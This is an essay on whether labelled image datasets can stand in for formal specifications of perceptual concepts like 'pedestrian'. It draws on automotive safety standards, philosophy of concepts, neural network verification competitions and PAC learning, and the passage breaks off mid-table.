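# Whether labelled datasets can stand in for formal definitions of perceptual concepts

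## Specifications, labelled datasets and concepts without definitions

A car with automatic braking has to detect the people in front of it. The part of its software that turns camera images and other sensor data into statements such as "pedestrian ahead" is called the perception component. In safety-critical fields such as aviation and car-making, engineers normally write a specification of what a component must do, then check the component against it. Nobody has managed to write such a specification for perception. Engineers instead collect images, have people mark which ones show a pedestrian, and train a neural network to reproduce the marks.

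Engineers disagree about whether labelled images can replace the missing definition. Some hold that no set of examples can replace a specification, while others hold that examples can. A third group would rather specify something other than the concept, and a fourth view is that the trained network can itself serve as the definition.

Suppose a programmer has to write by hand a function that takes an array of pixels, the grid of numbers a camera delivers, and returns yes if the image shows a pedestrian and no otherwise. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a study of how the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 applies to machine learning, write this as *Pedestrian: PixelArray → {yes, no}*. Specifying the input and output is easy, and so is writing code that reads the array and compares its numbers. The hard part is deciding what condition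 to test for, because the programmer cannot look it up anywhere.

### What a specification does

A specification states what a component must do for every input it may receive, so that people can check the component against it. The civil aviation guideline ARP4754A uses the word for a collection of requirements that together define a system's functions and attributes, according to Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. A formal specification is written in mathematics so that a program can help with the checking. In the usual procedure, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe it in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, the verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify. It outputs yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property.

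Sorting shows what a complete specification looks like. A routine that sorts numbers has to meet two conditions for every list it gets: each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it, and the output contains exactly the numbers of the input, each as often as it occurred there. Neither condition will do alone. A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies the first, and one that returns the list untouched satisfies the second. Together they leave exactly one right output for each input, which is what Salay and Czarnecki mean by a complete specification. (With only one of the two, the programmer would have a partial specification, an exact constraint that every correct answer must meet but that does not settle every answer.)

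The conditions apply even to lists that nobody has ever typed in. They use only number, order and counting, which a computer can evaluate directly on the input, unlike "pedestrian". Seshia and colleagues discuss a car module that distinguishes humans from other objects and ask what its specification is, but do not supply one. The paper on the verification toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) describes writing a formal specification for perception components as "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

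### How labels become a classifier

A labelled dataset is a finite set of inputs, each paired with the answer that people, or sometimes a software tool, gave for it. For the pedestrian function, it might be 100,000 street photographs, each marked yes or no.

Supervised training turns the dataset into a working function. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given an image, it produces a score, for example between 0 and 1. A loss function measures how far the score is from the label, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss across the whole dataset. Engineers then freeze the parameters and run the network on labelled images they had held back from training. The share it gets right on this test set is its measured accuracy.

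In the notation of Delseny and colleagues, the data are pairs (*xᵢ*, *uᵢ*) of input and label, and training adjusts the parameters *θ* to bring the function *h_θ* as close as possible to a target function *f*, which they describe as unknown. For sorting, *f* is known and a programmer can implement it. The labels in a pedestrian dataset give the values of *f* at 100,000 points, and usually little else about *f* is written down. Using this notation also means assuming that *f* exists, i.e. that every image has a right answer for the labels to record.

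### Two things that can be missing

The programmer has no condition to test for, either because the concept has no exact boundary in the world or because the boundary is exact but nobody has a rule for identifying it from sensor data.

Biologists can define living birds by ancestry, as the last common ancestor of the ostrich and the sparrow and all of its descendants. This definition includes penguins and excludes bats, regardless of appearance. But a camera does not record ancestry, so a programmer would need a rule that gets from pixel values to the right answer, even for a swift in flight or a heron half hidden in reeds. Nobody has written such a rule, and none could be perfect. A painted decoy and a live duck can produce the same pixel array, and a function has to return the same answer for the same array. At most, a pixel rule could capture whether an image looks as though it shows a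 bird.

The programmer also cannot state which inputs the function has to handle. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers from 0 to 255, so there are 256^150,528 possible images of that size, a figure with more than 360,000 digits. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for verifying perception systems using simulators, points out that all of these arrays are technically images, but few of them make sense and nobody can describe which.

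Still, the number of arrays is finite, so if every array had a settled answer, a formal definition would exist in a trivial sense, as a table listing them all. What people lack is a rule short enough to write down and inspect. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) makes this point with Kolmogorov–Solomonoff complexity, here the length of the shortest program that implements a specification, and reports a conjecture that many tasks have no formal description under a million lines of code. The paper's examples are tasks like translation and content recommendation, not vision, but the conjecture fits the failure to find a pixel rule for "bird". The paper also lists a second obstacle, that people cannot agree on what to specify, which has more to do with a concept's boundaries than with the length of its definition.

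"Pedestrian" lacks both a definite boundary and a rule for applying the word to pixels. No fact about ancestry or anatomy decides whether it covers someone pushing a bicycle, sitting in a wheelchair or lying in the road after a fall. A traffic authority could set the boundary by decree, but the programmer would still have no way to get there from pixels, as with "bird". A zoologist could demonstrate that labelling a bat as a bird is a mistake, but labelling a wheelchair user as a pedestrian may contradict only another person's ruling.

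### Trying to define "pedestrian"

Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". Delseny and colleagues, in a white paper by engineers at Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railways and elsewhere, point out that this excludes people in wheelchairs. They add in a footnote that the definition may therefore be invalid and not only ambiguous. That seems right, because "on foot" fairly clearly excludes wheelchair users, and the designer of a braking system means to include them.

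Delseny and colleagues then try "person", which is closer to the intent but much more ambiguous. Looking up "person" leads to "human", and each term is defined by another, supposedly more basic one "without ever reaching a fixed point". They grant that every definition outside mathematics has this problem, but they think it is most apparent in the domains where machine learning does well, because the gap between the concept and the available data is so wide there. A program that receives an array of numbers cannot rely on already knowing what people are, as a lawyer can when reading "person" in a statute.

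Technical bodies also disagree about who counts as a pedestrian. CCAM Taxonomy's *Pedestrian* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary for automated driving, uses the wording of a 2022 ISO document, "person who is travelling on foot". *Fact sheet vulnerable road users pedestrians*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, counts people with a walking frame or a pram but excludes wheelchair users and skaters. IEEE's *Pedestrians* includes people who use a personal mobility aid such as a wheelchair. It would be odd to call either definition mistaken, since someone who compiles crash statistics can give wheelchair users their own category, while a braking system has to stop for them whatever they are called. People who label images also need a definition, and the companies that employ them write their own.

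Salay and Czarnecki approach the problem through anatomy. They propose a condition, *Ped1*, which an object meets if it stands upright and consists of a head, a torso, a pair of arms and a pair of legs, all joined in the right way. To say what such a condition achieves, they use two standard notions. Write *F* for the correct classifier and *I* ⊨ *C* for "image *I* meets condition *C*". Then

- *C* is a sufficient condition if *I* ⊨ *C* implies *F*(*I*) = yes;
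- *C* is a necessary condition if *F*(*I*) = yes implies *I* ⊨ *C*.

A full definition would have to be both necessary and sufficient. *Ped1* is not necessary, and Salay and Czarnecki give three exceptions: a person sitting in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, and a person whose head is hidden behind another object. The third differs from the other two because the pedestrian does have a head, but the image doesn't show it. The failure is therefore in inferring the world from pixels and has nothing to do with where the concept's boundary lies.

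*Ped1* is not quite sufficient either. Salay and Czarnecki say that an object which meets it is a pedestrian "with high likelihood", but the formula for sufficiency does not allow for likelihood, so a single counterexample makes it false. A mannequin in a shop window is a counterexample, since it has all the parts and stands upright. Salay and Czarnecki mention mannequins themselves, as a reason to take an object's surroundings into account. The programmer can add clauses about shop windows, statues and advertising posters, but each clause introduces more words that the computer does not have.

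This last difficulty is the serious one, and putting the condition into logic makes it plain. Without the posture, Salay and Czarnecki's formula comes to this:

*Ped1*(*I*) ≡ *Object*(*I*) ∧ ∃ *l, l′, t, a, a′, h* ∈ *I* · *Leg*(*l*) ∧ *Leg*(*l′*) ∧ *Torso*(*t*) ∧ *Arm*(*a*) ∧ *Arm*(*a′*) ∧ *Head*(*h*) ∧ *Connected*(…) ∧ *l* ≠ *l′* ∧ *a* ≠ *a′*

The formula is true when the image contains two different legs, a torso, two different arms and a head, suitably joined. A computer cannot evaluate it as it can the conditions for sorting, though it looks just as exact. "At least as large as" can be evaluated on any two numbers, but *Leg* cannot be evaluated on a patch of pixels until someone defines "leg" in terms of pixels. Nobody has done that, for the same reasons that nobody has done it for "pedestrian", so the formula defines one concept that lacks a pixel definition using four others that also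 lack one. Salay and Czarnecki call this lack of definitions the grounding problem, after a related puzzle in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning.

They suggest solving this with a specification language closer to images. A wire-frame model of the body, with joints that bend the way human joints do, expresses roughly what *Ped1* was meant to express, and a program can try to fit it to a pixel array. They cite the Deformable Part Model, a method of this type that researchers have used successfully to detect pedestrians. They acknowledge that such a model still gets part of its content by training on examples. The specification therefore still depends on labelled images, through the model it uses.

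### Whether a definition is unfound or does not exist

After failing enough times to define "pedestrian", the programmer may conclude that the definition is very hard to find, or that there is none. If a definition exists, labels are a stopgap until somebody finds it, but if none exists, nobody can meet a standard that requires one. Philosophers and psychologists have argued over whether ordinary words in general have definitions.

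*The Classical Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the view that every complex concept has a definition, made up of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. For "square", the conditions are being four-sided and being a regular plane figure. One tests a proposed definition by looking for counterexamples, and merely possible ones count as much as actual ones. "A four-sided, closed plane figure" is too broad because it includes trapezoids, and "a red four-sided regular figure" is too narrow because it excludes squares of other colours. The method goes back to Socrates, and the engineers who raised the cases of wheelchair users and missing arms were using it, whether or not they meant to.

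On this theory, a failed attempt to define a concept shows only that no one has found the right conditions yet. In the version that The Encyclopedia of the Mind's *Classical Theory of Concepts* sets out, anyone who possesses an ordinary concept already knows its definition, so the programmer would only have to work out what he or she knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if concepts exist independently of minds, as platonists hold, the absence of such conditions from our own ideas is no evidence against the theory. That defence protects the theory from refutation but makes it no help to a programmer. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) remarks that there have been few successful definitions. Psychologists and cognitive scientists have almost universally given the theory up, though some philosophers still defend qualified versions.

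The best-known attack on it is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common and tells the reader to look instead of assuming that there must be something. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it does not win or lose. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of different sorts. Games are connected by overlapping similarities, which Wittgenstein calls "family resemblances" because build, eye colour and gait overlap in the same way among relatives. He compares the concept to a thread, which is strong even though no single fibre runs through its whole length.

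*Family resemblance and the problem of universals* (Hommen, 2025) reproduces a schematic example by the philosopher Renford Bambrough. Five objects each have four of the five features A to E, and each lacks a different one. No feature belongs to all five objects, but the exact rule "has at least four of the five features" covers them all. So the lack of a common feature does not by itself show that a concept has no definition. Wittgenstein considers a similar reply, that the instances share the disjunction of all their common properties, and dismisses it as playing with words. That may be a fair answer to someone looking for an essence, but a programmer would accept the disjunction because it would run as code.

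Wittgenstein's stronger point is that the list of cases is open. He says of the boundary of "game": "You can draw one; for none has so far been drawn." On this account, defining the word would mean deciding where its boundary lies rather than discovering it. He did not think this of every concept, and Hommen quotes him calling "cardinal number" rigorously circumscribed. Hommen also argues, against the usual reading, that Wittgenstein credits speakers with tacit knowledge of the principles by which a general term applies. If so, there is still something for the programmer to look for, though speakers may not be able to put it into words.

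In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues tested such ideas in the laboratory. *Categorization and Concepts*, by Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, describes a series of studies in which subjects listed the features of things like chairs, trout and buses, and the experimenters counted how many features the members of a category had in common. Members tended to share several, and Rosch argued that they need not all share a defining one. In 1975 Rosch and Carolyn Mervis used invented categories, so that subjects could not rely on outside knowledge. According to the Noba textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts*, the subjects saw one example after another and had to learn which category each belonged to. They learned the items with features common in the category first, and later rated those items as more typical. In a second experiment, items took longer to learn the more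 features they shared with the rival category. These results explain why people find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, which doesn't fly or sing, and swims as fish do.

A penguin is a poor example of a bird but still entirely a bird, so differences in typicality do not show that "bird" has no boundary. Noba reports two experiments that bear more directly on boundaries. In 1979, James Hampton asked people whether various things belonged to various categories and found a continuum with no obvious break. People narrowly counted sinks as kitchen utensils and narrowly excluded sponges. In a study published in 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked the same people such questions twice, two weeks apart, and found that they changed their minds about borderline items up to 22 percent of the time.

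Goldstone and colleagues report that most psychologists in the field do not believe that rules or discrete boundaries define most everyday concepts. A defender of the classical theory could reply that this evidence concerns only how people sort things, and that a definition might exist which people apply badly. Such a definition would not help much in training a network, because the labels come from people sorting things. People also do not sort by looks alone. When experimenters described an animal that looked exactly like a raccoon but had the organs, parents and offspring of a skunk, subjects often called it a skunk. Many people seem to assume, at least for animals, a boundary that they cannot see.

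Friedrich Waismann, a former collaborator of Wittgenstein's, argued in 1945 that definitions of empirical words can never be complete. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, explains that Waismann was attacking the doctrine that statements about material objects can be reduced to statements about sense data. A pixel rule for "pedestrian" would be a reduction of that sort. Waismann imagines finding a cat in the next room. He looks at it, strokes it and hears it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" so far doesn't determine whether it still applies to this animal.

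Waismann called this feature open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate as open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the predicate applies. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can remove the vagueness of "tall" by agreeing on a height, say 1.835 metres, but they cannot remove open texture in advance because they do not know where the next doubtful case will come from. Mathematical concepts do not have open texture, which is another reason sorting is so easy to specify. The standard legal example of open texture is a sign that reads "No vehicles in the park", and Ogleznev adds Segways and hoverboards to the cases it leaves unclear. It is also unclear whether people riding these machines are "pedestrians", a question that even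 a careful traffic lawyer would not have thought to address before hoverboards existed.

Many philosophers exempt natural-kind words from open texture because speakers defer to science for the boundary. Gold is whatever has the right atomic number, and "bird" would presumably be exempt too. Waismann did not make this exemption, and used gold as one of his own examples of open texture. Shapiro and Roberts do not take a side, though they point out that it is hard to say what makes a word a natural-kind term. "Pedestrian" hardly looks like one, since there is no science to defer to. It is more like "car" and "chair", which Shapiro and Roberts think plainly have open texture.

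The word can still be useful without a definition. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, a recent comparison of the two philosophers, criticises Waismann for seeming to think that only definitions can draw boundaries. If practice draws them too, a word may be sharper in use than in any written definition, and a large collection of labels might preserve some of that sharpness. Shapiro and Roberts add that speakers deal with new cases easily enough once they turn up, by ruling one way or the other, letting the word split into two senses, or coining a new term. They make the word precise enough for the purpose at hand and leave the rest open. A car maker can do the same and ignore far-fetched cases, such as a cat that rises from the dead. But it does need to consider new objects like hoverboards, which went on sale well within the working life of cars already on the road.

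## The view that a training set cannot replace a specification

Salay and Czarnecki write, "A training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification." They base this on how car makers normally show that software is safe, a procedure that relies on a specification at every step.

The argument grew out of *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers at Bosch and the testing company TÜV SÜD. The paper observes that anti-lock brakes and stability control rely on physical models of the car that are complete enough for engineers to derive a full technical specification and check the system against it. A system that reacts to traffic also has to interpret its sensor data and predict what other people will do. To act in time, it must rely on assumptions, some of which will be false in some situations. The paper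 calls the resulting weaknesses "fundamental and not avoidable", however good sensors and computers become. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, extended the point to machine learning, and Salay and Czarnecki developed it further in 2018.

### The V model

Under ISO 26262, work on a new function starts with a list of hazards, such as following another vehicle too closely. Engineers rate the risk of each hazard and set a safety goal to deal with it. The ratings, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), run from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Engineers refine each goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, then hardware and software requirements. They then design the software architecture and each unit. According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the unit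 design gives the details needed to code the unit, such as its inputs, outputs, error handling and behaviour.

On a diagram, these steps run down the left arm of a V, with the code at the bottom and the tests going up the right arm. Engineers verify each design against the specification one level above it, then test the units, and later the assembled software, against the designs on the opposite arm. In the safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, they can then trace the code back to the hazards it is supposed to prevent.

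Spanfelner and colleagues consider the goal of preventing an emergency brake from activating unintentionally. One way to refine this goal is to require that the brake stay off unless the system has detected an obstacle. A reviewer can argue about that step because both statements are in words and cover every situation. The next step requires defining an obstacle in terms of sensor readings.

For a pedestrian detector, the chain might run from "do not hit pedestrians" to "report every pedestrian within 50 metres", and then to a condition on pixel arrays. Nobody can write that condition, so the team uses 100,000 labelled photographs instead. This breaks the chain both before and after the photographs. A reviewer cannot verify that they express "every pedestrian", since they only show particular ones. The reviewer can compare the finished network's outputs with the labels on those photographs,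 but has nothing to compare them with for any other image. Spanfelner and colleagues state the general rule that engineers can verify a system only for inputs where its description defines an output.

Salay and colleagues grant that "identify pedestrians", though abstract, can be complete as a high-level requirement, and that engineers can trace it to hazards. Engineers can also write requirements for the data and check the images they collect against them. The problem arises only at the lower level, where the requirement has to be defined in terms of pixels.

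The problem remains in the 2018 edition of the standard. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that this edition still starts from a safe functional specification and deals only with deviations from it. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the opinion that nobody can fully specify a perception system "except for defining a training set". Salay and Czarnecki deny that defining a training set fully specifies the system.

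### What the examples leave out

Their main complaint is that a training set is necessarily incomplete, while a specification applies to a potentially infinite set of cases. A tester can make up any new list of numbers and use the two conditions for sorting to check the program's output. But the dataset doesn't give the right answer for a new photograph, so a person has to look at the picture. The network's answer can't be used as the reference, because it is what the tester wants to check. Testers of ordinary programs also try only finitely many inputs, but they can work out the right output for each one from the specification, and they can sometimes prove that the program is right on all the others.

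A finite sample might still be good enough if it resembled what the car will encounter, but nothing guarantees that it does. Salay and Czarnecki note that the camera used to collect the images may sit at a different angle from the cameras on the cars people buy, and that a city's appearance slowly changes after the images are collected. They also warn of overfitting, where the model learns incidental details of the dataset that do not hold elsewhere. Checking whether the sample is representative would require some description of the inputs the car can encounter, and nobody has a complete one.

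Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a perfectly representative dataset may contain few examples of them. Suppose one street image in 100,000 shows a person lying in the road. A representative set of 100,000 images then contains about one such picture. A network that gets only that picture wrong scores 99.999 percent, and correcting the mistake improves the training result very little. Salay and Czarnecki want datasets to represent high-risk inputs more heavily for this reason. A development team can add more pictures of people lying in the road, but this approach only helps with dangers somebody has thought of.

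Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better data alone would bring the error rate low enough for functions with a high Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Their reason is the "curse of dimensionality", the exponential growth in the number of cases as conditions are added. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or the sun is low, give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion.

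The remaining argument is that a match with the training labels shows only that training worked. Held-out test images are better evidence, but they usually come from the same collection as the training images, so if the training set has no wheelchair users, the test set probably lacks them too.

Test failures also mean something different for a network than for conventional software. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every failed software test as serious, since programmers can eliminate any error on an input they know about. Networks typically fail on some of their test images, and developers release them anyway. The standard tolerates a low failure rate in hardware, where parts break at random. Spanfelner and colleagues had also noticed that the standard uses probabilities to deal with what engineers don't know about the state of the hardware, but has no comparable method for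 incomplete models of traffic.

These arguments seem right, but they establish only that a dataset lacks properties that a specification has, not that a specification would make the car safe. Spanfelner and colleagues themselves supply a good counterexample to the stronger claim, from a court case about an airbag. The designers had represented an accident as acceleration above a threshold. This definition is exact, but other events can produce the same acceleration, so a system could meet the specification and still inflate the airbag at the wrong moment. Still, a critic can read the threshold and ask what else might exceed it, while the corresponding mistake is much harder to find in 100,000 photographs.

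### How many of the standard's methods still apply

Salay and Czarnecki tried to put a number on the damage. ISO 26262 recommends particular methods for verifying and testing software, and they asked which of them engineers could still use if something was missing. They considered a missing specification and, separately, a model that is not interpretable, meaning that people cannot follow how it arrives at its answers. For each ASIL *a* they calculated

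*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) · *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σ *R*(*m*, *a*)

where both sums run over all methods *m* of one type. *C*(*m*) is 1 if the method still applies and 0 if it does not. *R*(*m*, *a*) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. They then averaged the result over the four levels.

The standard's list of error-handling mechanisms, which is not part of this calculation, illustrates the weights. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation and independent parallel redundancy, and recommends static recovery and error-correcting codes, so the weights add up to 6. If redundancy were impossible, the score would be 4/6, or 0.67. At ASIL A, the standard makes no recommendation about redundancy, so the score would stay at 1 without it.

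| What the engineers have | Verification methods that apply | Testing methods that apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable program | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, uninterpretable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Walk-throughs and inspections require people to read the implementation, so they can't be used on an opaque network. Most tests require only an input and a way to tell whether the output is right, so a specification would make nearly all of them usable even if nobody understood the network.

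A typical pedestrian-detection network has neither a specification nor an interpretable structure, and the table has no row for that case. Since lacking both cannot leave more methods available than lacking one, at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods would remain.

These numbers do not measure safety. The formula leaves out how many faults a method finds, and its weights come from a standard intended for programs that people write. *C*(*m*) is also a yes-or-no judgement, although many methods partly work. The 2017 paper had a middle category for techniques that need adapting, and classed about 40 percent of the 34 techniques for software units as not applicable to machine learning at all. One of these, the rule against using a variable name for several purposes, has no counterpart in a trained network, and losing it hardly matters.

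Someone who trusts labels could also object to the score of 0.52. A labelled test image comes with an expected answer, which is what a test needs. Salay and Czarnecki allow tests based on requirements only for what a partial specification covers, so they appear to have assumed from the start that labels are not requirements. If so, the score illustrates their view but can't be evidence for it.

### What verifiers prove when there is no definition

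Formal verification is one of the methods in the standard, and researchers use it on image classifiers even though nobody has defined what the images show. They verify a property that can be stated without defining the concept. The usual one is local robustness, which means that small changes to a chosen image do not change the network's answer.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, define it as follows. The network *N* gives an image *x* one score for each class, and *N*(*x*)ᵢ is the score for class *i*. Take a reference image *x*₀, and let *i*₀ be the class to which the network gives the highest score there. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ within a distance *ε* if

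for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ *ε*, min over *i* ≠ *i*₀ of (*N*(*x*)ᵢ₀ − *N*(*x*)ᵢ) > 0.

The distance ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the pixel array. So the formula requires class *i*₀ to score higher than every other class even if all the numbers change at once, each by up to *ε*. On the usual scale, *ε* = 1/255 lets each colour value go up or down by one step out of 255. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows up to 3^150,528 variants, a number with more than 71,000 digits. A proof covers all of them, which no collection of test images could do.

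To find a proof, a verifier bounds how far each number inside the network could move if the pixels moved by up to *ε*, working layer by layer to the final scores. If *i*₀ stays ahead even in the worst case the bounds allow, the property holds. Often the bounds are too loose to show this. The verifier then picks one of the network's ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, and splits the problem into a case where the unit's input is negative and a case where it isn't. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds can get tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

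Researchers compare such tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each instance consists of a network, a property (such as robustness around one image for one value of *ε*) and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong result loses 150. The 2025 competition had eight teams, one of which withdrew, and 25 sets of instances (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 instances in all (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up's makers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

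The tools can now handle some large networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances in a set that uses VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these instances let only one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 values vary. The object detector in the competition is much smaller, a cut-down version of the YOLO detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove is that at least one of its boxes still finds the same object, and the winner proved this in 66 of 72 instances.

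Results on traffic signs were far worse. The most accurate of the three networks in that set recognises 96.45 percent of German signs correctly. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 instances, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36. These networks are unusual because their weights or activations are restricted to plus or minus one, so the result may not carry over to others. On a set of 200 everyday photographs from TinyImageNet, the best tool proved robustness for 139 and found counterexamples for 39. Still, the traffic sign results show that a network can be highly accurate on test images and have very little robustness to small changes in them.

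Training a network to be provably robust usually lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. One classifies 83.54 percent of the test images correctly, but only 66.04 percent both correctly and with a proof for *ε* = 2/255. For *ε* = 8/255, the corresponding figures for a network with the same architecture are 57.19 percent and 35.49 percent. These distances are small compared with the changes that occur on a road. Another set of instances concerns a moving camera, and its proposers give the example of a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

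None of these proofs shows that the network classified the original image correctly. In Ren and colleagues' definition, *i*₀ is whatever class the network chose. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a successful proof shows that it will make the same mistake on all the nearby variants. Researchers can restrict themselves to images that the network classifies correctly, but "correctly" then means in agreement with the label. The proof extends that label to a small neighbourhood of the image, even if the label is wrong.

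Requiring robustness around every possible image does not fix this either. Any image can become any other in at most 255 steps, each changing no pixel value by more than one. A network whose answer never changed within one step would therefore have to give the same answer for every image, whether it showed a pedestrian or an empty road. People have to choose the images around which the answer should stay constant, which again requires examples.

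Some verification problems come with their own requirements. The competition's ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, take five numbers describing the state of the aircraft. Because these inputs have a physical meaning, engineers can write conditions about them directly. The best tools settled all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47.

Another set takes a similar approach to camera images. A generator network produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree to within a margin. This goes beyond local robustness because the requested distance serves as the right answer. But the check covers only images that the generator can produce, and it assumes that the generator, which is itself trained, places the vehicle at the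 requested distance.

### Why the same authors still allow learning

Salay and colleagues accept that recognising pedestrians may require machine learning, and they do not conclude that car makers should avoid it. A car has to move around in a human world and recognise the categories that people use. The researchers cite psychological evidence that rules can specify such categories only in part, and that examples have to supply the rest. Recognising pedestrians may therefore be "inherently unspecifiable".

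If nobody can specify the function, a hand-written detector would fail the standard's requirement just as a network does. The 2017 paper therefore recommends relaxing the requirement for perception but keeping it for functions that engineers can specify fully. Before developers start, Salay and Czarnecki would have them decide whether a function can be fully specified. They think ordinary programming can "detect obstacles within 10 meters" with suitable sensors such as radar, so developers should not use learning for that. They would still use learning to detect all pedestrians within that distance.

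Where learning is necessary, they propose replacing the complete specification with two documents, the strongest partial specification that people can write and a set of requirements for what the dataset must contain. Engineers would then check the dataset against those requirements, as they would any other part of the design. For functions with a high ASIL, the 2017 paper adds safeguards around the network, such as a second pedestrian detector with a different model and different training data, so that a disagreement between the two reveals a possible error.

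Their psychological evidence also supports people who trust labels more, because it suggests that a definition made only of rules would be incomplete.

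## The view that examples can do the work of a definition

People who put more trust in labels agree that nobody can put "pedestrian" into rules, but they argue that the rules are unnecessary because both people and machines can learn a concept from examples. Under certain assumptions, a theorem gives a number of examples that is enough to learn the concept.

### Learning a concept without programming it

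In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) counts a program as learned if the machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. One of his examples is recognising familiar objects such as tables, which people have learned to do but find it hard to give an algorithm for. Valiant thought it would be especially significant if machines could learn such skills.

Valiant's learner has two sources of information. One supplies random instances of the concept, each as often as it occurs in nature. The other is an oracle, which tells the learner whether a given item falls under the concept. Valiant suggests that a human expert could be the oracle, and people who label street photographs do much the same job. He wants to avoid a teacher who presents examples in a planned order, because the order could encode the program, which would amount to giving the machine instructions.

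The concepts in Valiant's paper are formulas over yes-or-no features. In the simplest case, a concept is a list of features that every instance must have. The learner can start with all the features and strike out any that an instance lacks. Suppose the concept is "bird" and the features are "has feathers", "has a beak" and "flies". A robin has all three, so the list stays the same. When the learner sees a penguin, it strikes out "flies". Until then it wrongly rejects penguins, but it never accepts a bat, because every bird has feathers and so "has feathers" stays on the list. Valiant's definition of learnability requires the learner to find, with high probability and in a reasonable number of steps, a program that never accepts a non-instance and misses only a small share of instances.

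Neither "leg" nor "has feathers" has a definition in terms of pixels. Valiant allows the features to be raw inputs or concepts the machine has already learned, but his results suggested that machines might learn only fairly simple concepts in a single step. A teacher would then have to name intermediate concepts and put them in order "in the manner of a programmer". Neural networks have made this largely unnecessary, since training on pixels and labels produces intermediate features that nobody has named.

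### How many examples are enough

Researchers now call this theory probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) presents a version that allows both false positives and false negatives and takes a few lines to prove.

Let *H* be a finite set of candidate rules, each of which answers yes or no for every image. One of them is the target *f*, which always gives the right answer. The learner receives *m* images, drawn independently from a probability distribution *D*, along with *f*'s answer for each. It then picks any rule *h* in *H* that agrees with all *m* labels. The error of *h* is the probability that *h* and *f* disagree on a new image from *D*. Learning is probably approximately correct if

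Pr[error(*h*) ≤ *ε*] ≥ 1 − *δ*.

Here *ε* is the error that the user will tolerate, and *δ* is the tolerated risk that the *m* images happened to be misleading.

To find how large *m* has to be, call a rule bad if its error is greater than *ε*. A bad rule agrees with *f* on one random image with a probability below 1 − *ε*, and on *m* independent images with a probability below (1 − *ε*)^*m*. There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with all the labels is at most |*H*|(1 − *ε*)^*m*. This is no more than |*H*|e^(−*εm*), because 1 − *ε* ≤ e^(−*ε*). Requiring that last quantity to be at most *δ* and taking logarithms gives

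*m* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)).

With that many images, every bad rule has probably disagreed with some label, so whichever rule the learner picks is probably a good one.

Suppose each rule takes 20 bits to write down, so that *H* contains 2^20 rules, or about a million. For *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, the bound is (13.86 + 3.00)/0.01, or about 1,700 images. The table shows how changing one of the three quantities affects the bound.

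| Rules in *H* | Risk of a misleading sample, *δ* | Tolerated error, *ε* | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 0.05 | 1 in 100 | 1,686 |
| 2^40 | 0.05 | 1 in 100 | 3,073 |
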